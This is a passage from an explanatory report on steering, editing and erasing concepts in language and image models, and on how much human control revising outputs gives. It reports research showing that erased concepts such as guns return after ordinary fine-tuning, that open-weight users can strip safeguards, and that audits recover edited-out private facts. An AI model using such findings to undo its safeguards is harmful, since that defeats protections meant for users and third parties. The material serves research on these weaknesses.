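A forecast that is wrong about a quarter of the time can help decide what to test first, but it can't replace testing. The ratings are another weak point. A second AI judge agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for only four of 15 selected behaviours.

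### Models with named concepts

Activation steering usually looks for directions in a model that wasn't designed to have them. The company Guide Labs instead built more than 33,000 named concepts into the training of Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*). Software labelled passages of the training text with these concepts, and the model learned a direction for each one.

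Just before the output, the model's signals pass through a module that splits them into concepts. The score of each possible next token is an exact sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The unnamed concepts are directions that the model learned without labels. The final version uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts at each token, so the named concepts account for only part of the output.

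To strengthen a concept, software adds the concept's direction to the model's activations. The same strength would affect some concepts much more than others, so the software adjusts it for each concept. If a direction raises the score of its most affected token by 2 points per unit, and the target is 10 points, the software uses a strength of 5. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives the model a vague prompt about things to know before starting. Without steering, the model writes instructions for installing a computer game. Adding a named concept, such as tenancy law, changes the subject.

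Suppressing a concept is harder because simply subtracting it can make unrelated words more likely. If a concept lowers a word's score by 2, removing the concept raises the score by 2. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed academic publishing this way, words like "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They now subtract only the concept's positive contributions, which lowers the scores of publishing words without changing the others.

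In an early test with 100 concepts, steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783, while text quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Madsen and colleagues later trained the model to respond to added concepts. In a controlled comparison on another steering benchmark, this training raised the concept score from 1.208 to 1.244 and quality from 0.989 to 1.139, with little change in general ability. The finished base model averaged 51.6% on seven ability tests, compared with 48% to 67% for six open models of similar size. Guide Labs says those six models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training.

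Basu and colleagues got much worse results when they used the concepts to correct mistakes. Steerling-8B recognised 47 of the hazard cases written by doctors and missed 85. Changing the 20 concepts most closely related to each type of hazard corrected at most about a fifth of the misses and made about half of the correct answers wrong. In the main test, the best setting corrected 17 misses and made 25 correct answers wrong. Changing random concepts in the same way corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, so the names of the concepts made no measurable difference.

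The study appeared in March 2026, before the report on steering practice, and a newer version might do better. It also replaced the concept levels directly instead of adding a direction. Still, moving a text towards tenancy law is much easier than getting a medical judgement right. Users need to test a control on the actual task to find out whether it works, because its name only describes what it is supposed to change.

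### An editable working state

Long conversations create another problem for control. Suppose the organiser tells an assistant that the volunteers will meet on Tuesday, and later that they will meet on Thursday. Tuesday may stay in the assistant's memory, and even if she sends another message to correct it, the model will have both days and may use the wrong one.

*Transfiver* (Park, Yoon and Lim, 2026) proposes a model with a single lasting memory that the user can see and edit. Everything the system keeps from earlier interactions must be in this memory and nowhere else. This can be tested by saving the memory and loading it into a fresh copy of the model, which should then behave the same way. In the paper's small test model, the memory consists of numbered slots, and a user's edit directly replaces the numbers the model uses to compute its answer.

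They tested part of the idea on 44 cases from real conversations in which a user had replaced an old piece of information. Leaving the old entry out of the prompt worked for one turn, but the entry returned on the next turn in 31 cases. Entries marked as retracted in the state never returned. With retraction, three small language models gave the current information on the next turn in 29 to 31 cases, compared with 19 to 23 when the entry was only left out of the prompt. The user could also restore a retracted entry.

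A retracted entry stays out by design, since the software is built to skip it. The test is better evidence that ordinary prompt management has a problem than that Transfiver works at scale. The test model handles only a fixed set of categories, and free-form language remains an open problem. When Park and colleagues withdrew one of two contexts, the model usually answered from the other instead of indicating that it had no answer.

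*Mutable Transcripts* (2026) describes a simpler option for ordinary chat. The user switches to an "Edit History" mode and writes what should change, and the system rewrites the whole conversation and continues from the new version. The organiser could ask it to replace Tuesday with Thursday everywhere. This takes no technical skill, but in a long conversation the model may also change things she didn't mention, as it may when rewriting a document.

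### Sliders for image attributes

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) applies the difference of averages to an image model's text encoder. A language model writes pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as "a portrait of a sad person" and "a portrait of a happy person". The software averages the encodings on each side, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the result, multiplied by an adjustable strength α, to the encoding of the user's prompt.

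It adds the direction only to the relevant words in the prompt, such as "man" when adding a smile. Steering only the first token had little effect, while steering every token changed too much of the picture.

The example prompts can introduce side effects. When most of the old people in them were men and most of the young ones women, the age slider also changed the person's gender. Balancing the prompts and averaging only the words for "young" and "old" reduced the problem.

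Too little steering has no visible effect, and too much spoils the picture or changes its subject. The software therefore makes about 14 test pictures, measures how different they look, and spaces the slider positions so that each step changes the picture by a similar amount. It also drops positions where the picture differs too little or too much from the original.

Ekin and Gandelsman compared their slider with five others. Their measures included edit success, an automatic score for how far the requested change appears, and unevenness, which is ideally zero. Unevenness compares each step's share of the requested change with its share of the total visual change. If two steps each make half of the visual change but the first makes 80% of the requested change, unevenness is ½(|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3.

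| Slider | Extra training | Edit success | Unevenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SliderEdit | Yes | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Kontinuous Kontext | Yes | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Flux Slider | Yes | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| SAEdit (autoencoder features) | Yes | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| FluxSpace | No | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Ekin and Gandelsman, with Flux.dev | No | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Ekin and Gandelsman, with Qwen-Image-Edit | No | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The smoothest sliders also changed the image least, so a low unevenness score means little by itself. The sliders also ran on different image models. Ekin and Gandelsman's method did much better with Qwen-Image-Edit than with Flux.dev, so part of any difference in the table comes from the underlying model.

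A slider for how crowded the square looks would be more convenient for the organiser than rewriting the prompt ten times. But it would not keep the town hall exactly the same, and it can't add an ability the model lacks. Ekin and Gandelsman could not make a slider for the number of fingers on a hand, because their model drew five even when the prompt asked for six.

### Who can use these controls

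Most of these methods need access that an ordinary chat or image app doesn't give.

| Method | What it requires | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Steering directions and autoencoder features | Weights, and code that changes activations during a run | Specialists |
| Forecasting side effects | Weights, and a large set of rated answers | Specialists |
| Steerling-8B's named concepts | The downloaded model and some programming | Developers, who can pick a concept from a list |
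| Transfiver | A research prototype | Researchers |
| *Mutable Transcripts* | A chat interface with this mode | Ordinary users |
| Image sliders | Access to the text encoder, and a language model for the setup | Specialists to build, ordinary users to operate |

Building a control is the harder part, since moving a slider takes no training. In Ekin and Gandelsman's system, preparing a new attribute took a little over a minute, and adapting it to a new prompt took about half a minute. A hosted model's provider could do this work in the background and show customers only the slider. Customers would then depend on the provider to decide which attributes get a slider and how far each slider can move.

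A provider can also use activation steering without giving users any control over it. It could make every answer more cheerful or more cautious, and the change would not appear anywhere in the conversation. Someone who runs a downloaded model can decide which directions the software adds, or remove them all.

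## Correcting a model by changing its weights

Unlike activation steering, changing a model's weights has a lasting effect. The festival organiser might want this because her image model keeps swapping the digits in dates, her language model addresses letters to a sponsor's former director, and she must not publish posters in a certain artist's style. Fine-tuning, or further training, can correct the dates. Knowledge editing rewrites a single stored fact, such as the director's name, and concept erasure stops an image model from producing a subject or style.

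### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning every weight produces a second model as large as the first. *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced low-rank adaptation, calls it prohibitively expensive to run many such copies of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. Most weights belong to matrices, which turn one list of activations into another. For a matrix W and an input x, the adapted model computes

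h = Wx + BAx

where training changes only the two small matrices A and B. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or 1,000,000 numbers. With a rank of 8, A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns, and B has 1,000 rows and 8 columns. Together they contain 8 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 16,000 numbers, which is 1.6% as many. The add-on reduces the 1,000 inputs to 8 numbers before expanding them again, so it can't make every change that full fine-tuning could.

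The reduction is greater for larger matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width. At that width, a rank of 8 requires 65,536 numbers instead of almost 16.8 million. For GPT-3, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers and a third of the memory, with results at least as good as those of full fine-tuning.

*A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) describes the add-ons as "pluggable". The organiser could load one for posters and leave it out for everything else, which restores the original model exactly. She could also add BA to W permanently, so the model runs as fast as before, but then she would need a saved copy to undo the change.

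Fine-tuning works best for habits and styles that many examples share. *Steering Vision at Scale* (Materzyńska, 2025) describes training an image model on data without art, then using a small add-on to teach it artistic styles, each from a few works. A single fact is harder to correct this way, because training on it doesn't specify which other answers should stay the same.

### Rewriting a single fact

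The main approach to knowledge editing began with ROME in 2022 and MEMIT in 2023, two methods from Kevin Meng and colleagues. These methods find the layer that seems to hold a fact, then calculate a small change to the layer's weights that alters the fact.

Suppose the brewery Nordbräu has replaced its director, Anna Berg, with Jonas Keller. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* how an edit would work. The software gives the model the prompt "The director of Nordbräu is" and tests where changing the activations affects the answer most. This is often at the last token of the subject, "Nordbräu", in certain layers. The software then searches for activations there that would make the model answer "Jonas Keller".

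Let k be the activations that enter the chosen weight matrix W, and m the output that would lead to the new answer. The software looks for a change Δ that minimises

Σ ‖(W + Δ)k − m‖ + λ Σ ‖(W + Δ)k′ − m′‖

The first sum is over the facts to change, and the second is over a sample of other text, where m′ is the output that preserves the model's current behaviour. λ sets how much this preservation counts.

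Without the second sum, the smallest change that works exactly for one fact is Δ = (m − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk). For example, if k = (1, 0), the current output is (2, 1) and the desired output is (0, 3), the edit subtracts 2 from the output's first number and adds 2 to its second. The output for (0, 1) stays the same, but (0.6, 0.8) partly overlaps with k, so its output gets 60% of the change. Facts with activations similar to Nordbräu's may therefore change too.

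MEMIT can edit many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. He, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* that researchers still dispute whether a network stores individual facts in particular places.

### Four tests for an edit

He and colleagues use four tests. For the brewery, they might look like this:

| Test | Question after the edit | Correct result |
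|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the edit works | The director of Nordbräu is … | Jonas Keller |
| Generalisation: it holds under rephrasing | Who runs Nordbräu? | Jonas Keller |
| Locality: unrelated facts stay the same | Who runs the town theatre? | The same answer as before |
| Portability: its consequences follow | Which company does Jonas Keller run? | Nordbräu |

Suppose Keller used to run the town's waterworks. After the edit, the model will probably still name him as head of the waterworks, because the software calculated the change from the activations at "Nordbräu" and a question about the waterworks produces different activations. If the sample of text to preserve includes the waterworks, the edit even protects the outdated answer. The new fact also doesn't imply that Keller left his old post, since one person can hold two posts and the edit doesn't name a successor. The organiser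 would need a second edit for the waterworks. If the organiser instead added the sentence "Jonas Keller left the waterworks to run Nordbräu" to the prompt, the model could infer that he no longer holds the old post.

He and colleagues tested portability with questions that used other names for the subject, drew conclusions from the changed fact or reversed the relationship. They inserted a whole collection of facts into Llama-3.1-8B, one after another, and had a larger model judge the answers. They compared weight editing with a simple system that stores the corrections as text, looks up the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt.

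| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
| ROME | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit (a later method, designed to protect other knowledge) | 69.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| Text store | 84.4% | 75.6% | 16.0% | 46.4% |

AlphaEdit got most of the edited facts right when the question matched the edit, but its portability score was only about five points higher than the unedited model's. The text store did much better, but it also failed more than half of the portability questions. Locality was low even without edits, so only the differences in that column are informative.

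Models that write out their reasoning before answering can also drop an edited fact along the way. In one case, the researchers had edited a model to name "Dagobert" as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The model began with that name, then wrote "Wait, no" and settled on a different one.

### Why earlier scores were too high

Earlier studies of model editing often reported success rates of about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, checked such figures with QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three widely used question-answering collections. They used six editing methods to correct questions that three language models had answered wrongly, making each edit on a fresh copy of the model. On average, the edits succeeded 95.6% of the time under the usual scoring but only 38.9% under realistic scoring.

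Much of the difference came from giving the model information that a user wouldn't have. Under the usual scoring, the software fed the model the correct answer token by token as it wrote, so one wrong word couldn't lead to another. It also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. In a test with ROME on Llama-3-8B, 78.3% of answers were right with this cutoff, but only 55.6% when the model stopped by itself. One edited model correctly named April 1st as the date of April Fools' Day, then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd".

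Liu and colleagues found another weakness by adding the word "not" to prompts. After an edit that changes a person's mother tongue from French to English, a model shouldn't complete "The mother language of this person is not" with "English". The researchers made 2,000 edits with each of nine methods. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary prompts from one collection and to 69.4% of the negated ones. They conclude that edits mainly link a name to an answer without changing the model's understanding of the person.

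Their results vary more than this conclusion suggests. On another of their four collections, MEMIT's rate for negated prompts was only 6.2%. Small models may also handle "not" badly even without edits. But a second test supports the conclusion. After MEMIT edits using the first collection, Qwen2.5-7B produced the new answer 93.4% of the time but correctly answered only 37.3% of true-or-false questions about the same facts.

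### Thousands of edits in a row

A model in regular use would need new corrections all the time. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, average success fell to about 10%. The best method, a form of fine-tuning, got 40.5% of the edited facts right but destroyed most of the unrelated knowledge they tested. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, preserved all the unrelated answers but got at most 2.2% of the new facts right.

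Newer methods keep working through many more edits. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 17,000 to 20,000 edits in groups of 100. On Mistral-7B, the scores of MEMIT and AlphaEdit fell to zero on all four test collections. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 86% on one collection but only 6% on another. Their own method, StableEdit, scored between 75% and 98% across three models. After 500,000 edits, it still scored 71% to 75%.

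StableEdit and similar methods adjust each edit according to all the earlier ones. They compute

z̃ = (z − μ)/σ

where z contains the signals from which the software calculates the edit, and μ and σ are their average and spread over all edits so far. This keeps each change to a moderate size. It also makes successive changes nearly perpendicular, so they interfere less with one another. Later edits even worked better when earlier ones had come first, because the software had better estimates of μ and σ.

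*HiEdit* (2026) instead edits different layers for different facts. In its examples, both early and recent edits were still in place after 20,000 changes, whereas older methods often lost the early ones.

Models that retain more edited facts still often give wrong answers when a question depends on what follows from those facts. On questions that require combining several facts, StableEdit scored 37.2% with Mistral-7B, compared with 29.9% for a variant whose edits had almost no effect. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 10% above because Ma and colleagues didn't use QAEdit.

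Making many edits can cause damage that the four tests don't detect. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B and then asked it about other facts. For each question, a search system supplied a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. The model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly before editing, 47.1% after cautious edits with LoRA and 45.4% after edits with MEMIT.

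The cautious LoRA edits did not change the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, but they did harm its judgement of evidence. Random weight changes of the same size did almost no such harm, so the damage came from the editing itself. The loss would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every question in the evidence test came with conflicting documents. Still, editing the weights can make a model worse at using documents that might have corrected it.

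Anand also found that three of five combinations of model and method fell to the level of guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits, even though their reported edit success was still 100%. A developer who checks only whether the model gives the new facts could therefore release a broken model.

### Removing a subject or style from an image model

Developers use concept erasure to stop an image model from producing nudity, weapons, a real person's face or a living artist's style. One common method retrains the network's response to the concept's name. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, write the new training target as

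ε* = ε(no prompt) − λ[ε(concept) − ε(no prompt)]

where each ε on the right is the original model's noise estimate for the same noisy picture. The bracket contains what the concept's name adds to the estimate, and the minus sign reverses it. If one value of the estimate is 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the concept, a λ of 1 gives a target of −0.1. The edited model then moves away from the concept when it gets the name.

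Other methods calculate the weight change directly, as ROME does, which can be very fast. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports removing 100 celebrities from a model in 4.3 seconds on one graphics processor. Much of the research uses older versions of Stable Diffusion, but *GEM* (2026) extends erasure to FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. It reports stronger removal than an earlier method, with less damage to images generated from harmless prompts.

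According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), researchers usually measure whether the concept is gone and whether the model still draws everything else well. These measures correspond to reliability and locality, and they too can miss a lot. In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six methods with 5,056 prompts and four pictures per prompt. The prompts named everyday objects of varying size, colour and material.

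Before erasure, the requested object appeared in about 92% of the pictures. Afterwards, the erased objects still appeared in 23% to 35%, depending on the method. Objects the model was supposed to keep appeared in only 53% to 67%. Those most similar to the erased object were affected most, so an organiser who removes one painter's style might also lose some of a related painter's style.

Erasing a broad category often didn't stop a model from drawing its members. A model with "vehicle" erased could still draw cars, and for six categories this kind of failure occurred more than 80% of the time. Erasing an object also made its properties more likely to appear on other things. When a prompt asked for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model with "couch" erased might draw a blue plant.

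### Whether erased concepts stay erased

A model edited to erase a concept may have lost it, or may only avoid it when a prompt names it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. With direct prompts, a classifier found the erased concept in 0% to 4.4% of the pictures. Stricter tests found traces of it, in up to 71% of the pictures for one method.

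That method also preserved unrelated concepts best. The classifier recognised them 75% of the time, compared with about 52% for the two most thorough methods. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that still contains much of the unwanted concept and one that has become worse at other things.

A concept that seems to have been erased can return without anyone trying to restore it. Li and colleagues erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then customised the edited models for an unrelated subject, as ordinary users do. With one earlier method, the failure rate rose from 2% to 24%. With others it rose by only 2 to 14 percentage points, though some of these had erased less to begin with.

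Li and colleagues' method keeps the rate at 6% after the same customisation. It avoids changing the parts of the network that later fine-tuning tends to preserve or restore, and erases the concept by changing other parts. They acknowledge that no weight-based erasure, including theirs, can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately teaches the model the concept again. For open-weight models, this is part of the larger problem of users removing safeguards after release.

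Language models can also retain facts that were edited out. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes an audit that recovered about 80% of the old facts across three models and five editing methods, without changing any weights. The audit also made unedited models better at recalling facts, which may explain part of its success. But a company that edits a model to remove someone's private information can't assume the information is gone just because the model no longer gives it in reply to ordinary questions.

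### Keeping the correction in text

The organiser could instead write "Jonas Keller has been the director of Nordbräu since May" in the prompt, or in a document that the model is given before answering. The weights keep the old fact, and the model may still answer from it, but anyone can read the correction.

| Where the correction is | How to inspect it | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Read it | Delete the sentence |
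| Document the model consults | Read the document, and check which passage the software retrieved | Delete or replace the entry |
| Separate LoRA add-on | Test the model with and without it | Unload the add-on |
| Edited weights | Test the model, or compare its weights with the original | Restore an earlier copy, or try to remove the edit |

Comparing weights shows which numbers changed, but not what the change does. In Anand's experiment, MEMIT altered five matrices. Each change alone had almost no effect on how the model weighed evidence, so an inspector who tested them separately would have missed the damage they did together.

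Reversing a weight edit is also harder than deleting a sentence. If the organiser restores the copy from before the Nordbräu edit, she loses every later correction as well. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) presents a method meant to remove chosen facts while keeping the rest. It reports that the other edits largely survive and that general abilities stay close to those of the edited model. Deleting a line from a text file is more reliable, because it leaves every other line unchanged.

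Supplying corrections as text has drawbacks too, because a prompt has limited room and a document helps only if the software finds the right passage. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a text store with AlphaEdit after 1,000 corrections. The text store was more reliable (84.8% against 74.0%) and took no time to edit, but each answer took about twice as long. The extra time may be expensive for a service with millions of users, but someone writing a few letters to sponsors would hardly notice it.

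A text correction also applies only where someone supplies it. This suits a user who wants to correct her own letters without affecting anyone else's, and it works with a hosted model. It is less useful to a developer who wants to stop a downloadable model from drawing a real person, because whoever runs the model can leave the instruction out. Erasure is imperfect, but it is part of the weights that people download.

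Text also can't give the model a skill it lacks. If the image model swaps digits even when the prompt contains the right date, another document with the same date won't help. The organiser would do better to correct the director's name in a text file and train a separate LoRA add-on for the dates.

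## When revising an output counts as human control

The festival organiser can correct a fact in a document, mask a date on a poster or retrain a model. What she publishes may still be outside her control, because she may not use these tools or may use them on the wrong things. The argument that revising an output gives the user control has four premises:

1. The user knows what they want.
2. They notice where the output departs from it.
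3. They are able to change it.
4. They do change it.

If all four are true, the final version matches the user's wishes because of something the user did. If any is false, the user may have taken part without deciding the result.

The experiments on steering and local editing mostly test the ability to change an output, and their results are mixed. People who tried to reproduce an image by prompting usually failed, but correcting one line of a poster is easy with a careful mask. The other three premises depend more on the person than on the model.

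### Knowing what one wants

Few people who ask for a poster have a finished picture in mind. Most of the researchers who made diagrams for Wu and colleagues said the first draft had influenced what they wanted.

A human designer's sketch can have the same effect, so this isn't necessarily a loss of control. The organiser may ask for a daytime scene, get a square lit by lanterns, and realise it suits the festival better. She has then used the draft to find out what she wants. But she may also keep the lanterns only because they came first, even though she would have preferred something else had she seen it. The draft has then anchored her revision, and her later edits start from a feature the model introduced.

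Interviews can't separate these cases, because people in both would say the draft influenced them. An experiment could give people the same task but different first drafts, and have some of them write down their requirements beforehand. If the final versions resembled the draft each person started with, even where it conflicted with their written requirements, that would be good evidence of anchoring.

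Anchoring matters more when the draft makes an argument. If the organiser asks for a letter to the town council about noise limits, the draft may include a concession she hadn't considered. She may polish its wording without asking herself whether she agrees with it.

### Whether people read what they approve

Software companies keep unusually good records of how people check AI output. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, which colleagues can comment on, approve or reject. The records show whether anyone reviewed the change and whether the reviewer wrote anything.

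*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-created. Review also changed a great deal over the period.

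| Share of all pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests also grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests the company had a month in early 2025, it now had about 310. Of these, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

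A reviewer who approves code without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong, and the programmer who gave the AI its instructions may have checked the result before submitting it. But the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had limited time for careful reading and mostly gave the extra work a quick look.

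Reviewers did not give AI-written code less attention than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-labeled ones were about as likely as others to get a human review. After the goal was announced, they also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Human review declined as the volume of code grew, whether people or AI wrote it.

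Studies of other projects also found less thorough review, though their results differ on whether AI-written code is reviewed less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations, many of them AI developers. People consistently reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. The rate for those with traces was typically lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI and to 46% for the rest, some of which may also contain AI-written code.

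In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot* (2026) examined, most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without an explicit review. About two thirds of them came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Without AI, these contributors waited longer for a merge than core members did, but with AI their changes went through faster and with less scrutiny, even though they were the changes that most needed a second reader.

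Reviewers also report more work. In a survey with 239 valid responses, *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) found that 77.8% had seen more pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. These are impressions, but they are consistent with the company's records.

AI may also weaken people's sense that the work is theirs, and He and colleagues cite a 2026 study on AI assistants as evidence that AI-generated code weakens both code ownership and developers' understanding. Someone who doesn't understand a passage is less likely to notice that it departs from what they wanted.

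### Twice the output, no more reversals

Despite the thinner review, the company's code did not visibly get worse. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues link an increase of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of AI. They could not tell how much of the rest came from AI, because it reached all developers at once. Developers did not raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines.

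Reverts, which developers use to undo faulty changes, fell slightly as a share of pull requests over the period. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

This is good evidence against the view that quality collapses unless a person comments on every change. If reviewers had let through many obvious faults, developers would probably have had to undo more changes. Automated reviewers may be catching many of the errors that people used to catch, and programmers may be testing their code before anyone else sees it.

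But people revert a change only if they notice the fault. Suppose four of every 100 changes used to be faulty, and people noticed half of the faults and reverted two changes. If six are now faulty and people notice a third, they still revert two. The revert rate therefore can't show that faults have become more common and that people notice a smaller share of them.

He and colleagues say their quality measures are short-term and miss defects, incidents and how easy the code is to maintain. The company may also have used its AI label more often for safe changes. The study did not measure whether anyone at the company understood the added code or whether it was useful, and a working feature that nobody wanted will not show up as a revert.

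Code is also a favourable case because programmers can run automated tests, and Python was the only domain in which nearly all models preserved documents well over repeated edits. A festival programme has no such test for a band listed on the wrong stage, so the error is likely to reach visitors if nobody reads the text first.

### Tracking and tracing

The fourth premise is too strict. Someone who reads a correct draft carefully and leaves it alone is still in control of it, because they would have changed it if it had been wrong.

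Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) make this "would have" the centre of their theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They developed the theory for weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, and also applied it to self-driving cars. Diplomats and campaigners had called for "meaningful human control" over such weapons without defining it in detail. Having a person present was clearly not enough, because they might only press a button by reflex when a light goes on.

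Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A phobia fails the first requirement, because someone who is terrified of going outside may stay indoors even when a person in the street needs help. Brainwashing fails the second, because the behaviour responds to somebody else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that include machines, and derive two necessary conditions for human control.

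The condition they call tracking requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. If those reasons or facts were different, the result would be different too. A good record doesn't prove that a system meets this condition. Their example is software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work well, but most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the software was only detecting the snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

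Their other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Although they all mean well, none of them is in a position to prevent a mistake. A legal duty alone doesn't solve this, because people who rely on computers for decisions may come to feel less responsible for the consequences.

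The theory concerns moral reasons, so it becomes relevant when an edited output can hurt someone. It is little help in deciding whether the lanterns on a poster should be a warmer color.

### Rewriting, approving unread and choosing a variant

Suppose the organiser has a language model use the stallholders' forms to draft a notice about nuts in the festival food. The draft lists the satay skewers as nut-free, although the stallholder's form mentions peanut sauce.

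If she compares the draft with the forms, corrects the satay line and rewrites the rest in plainer words, she meets both conditions. Her notice would have been different if the forms had been different. She also knows that models make such mistakes and that visitors would rightly blame her for one.

But she could also spend an hour making the notice friendlier without opening the forms. Even if she changed 80% of the words, the satay line would be the same whatever was in the sauce. She would be revising for tone, which matters little here. The amount of text someone changes is therefore a poor measure of control. A person who checks 20 dishes and corrects one word has more control over this notice than someone who rewrites every sentence for style.

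If she approves the notice without reading it, her approval doesn't depend on its content. Tracking then fails unless something else in the process checks the notice, such as software that compares each dish with its form. Similarly, a company may keep its code under control without a person reading every line if its tests reliably catch faults and cover what people care about.

Whether the unread notice meets the tracing condition depends on what she knew. If she knew that models make factual errors and approved it anyway, her responsibility traces back to that decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the time of the accident but is responsible for having chosen to drink. So it can be fair to blame her for a notice she didn't control. If she wrongly believed that the product checked its facts, while its developer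 knew its limits and expected customers to check, she and the developer are in the position of the commanders and the programmers.

Someone who picks one of four variants falls in between, because the choice can affect only what differs between them. If the four notices differ in tone but all list the satay as free of nuts, picking one won't correct the error. Asking for more variants may not help, since the same model, given the same forms, is likely to repeat the mistake. The organiser can still reject all four, and that option may give her more control than choosing among them.

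The direction a user gives by choosing among outputs can be measured in bits. Picking one of four equally likely variants supplies log₂ 4 = 2 bits, enough to answer two yes-or-no questions, such as whether a poster should be a drawing or a photograph and whether it should show day or night. Everything else in the poster comes from the model. Repeated choices supply more information. In the image steering that Vafa and colleagues tested, users chose among three options in each of four rounds, so there were 3⁴ = 81 possible routes, or about 6.3 bits. This is very little compared with the detail in a picture, but it can be enough if the choices concern what the user cares about.

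Tracking also doesn't require the reasons to be the user's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow them to come from designers, legislators or others involved. A hosted model that refuses to draw a real politician on a poster may be responding to its developer's reasons as intended, in which case the output is under human control but not the user's. Control also doesn't make a result good. Someone who uses a model to forge an official notice and checks every line may fully meet both conditions.

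Under the theory, users have a duty to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do, so its designers have a duty not to make that check unreasonably difficult. In a text editor, a view that shows what changed would help. Designers can also limit the situations a system has to deal with. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that can't interact safely with cyclists. Similarly, if a model can change only the masked date on a poster, the organiser has only one line to check.

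### Copyright as a legal test

Officials and judges have had to decide how much a person must contribute to an AI output to count as its author. In the United States, copyright requires a human author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) treats authorship largely as a question of control over what it calls expressive elements, such as the composition of a picture or the wording of a text.

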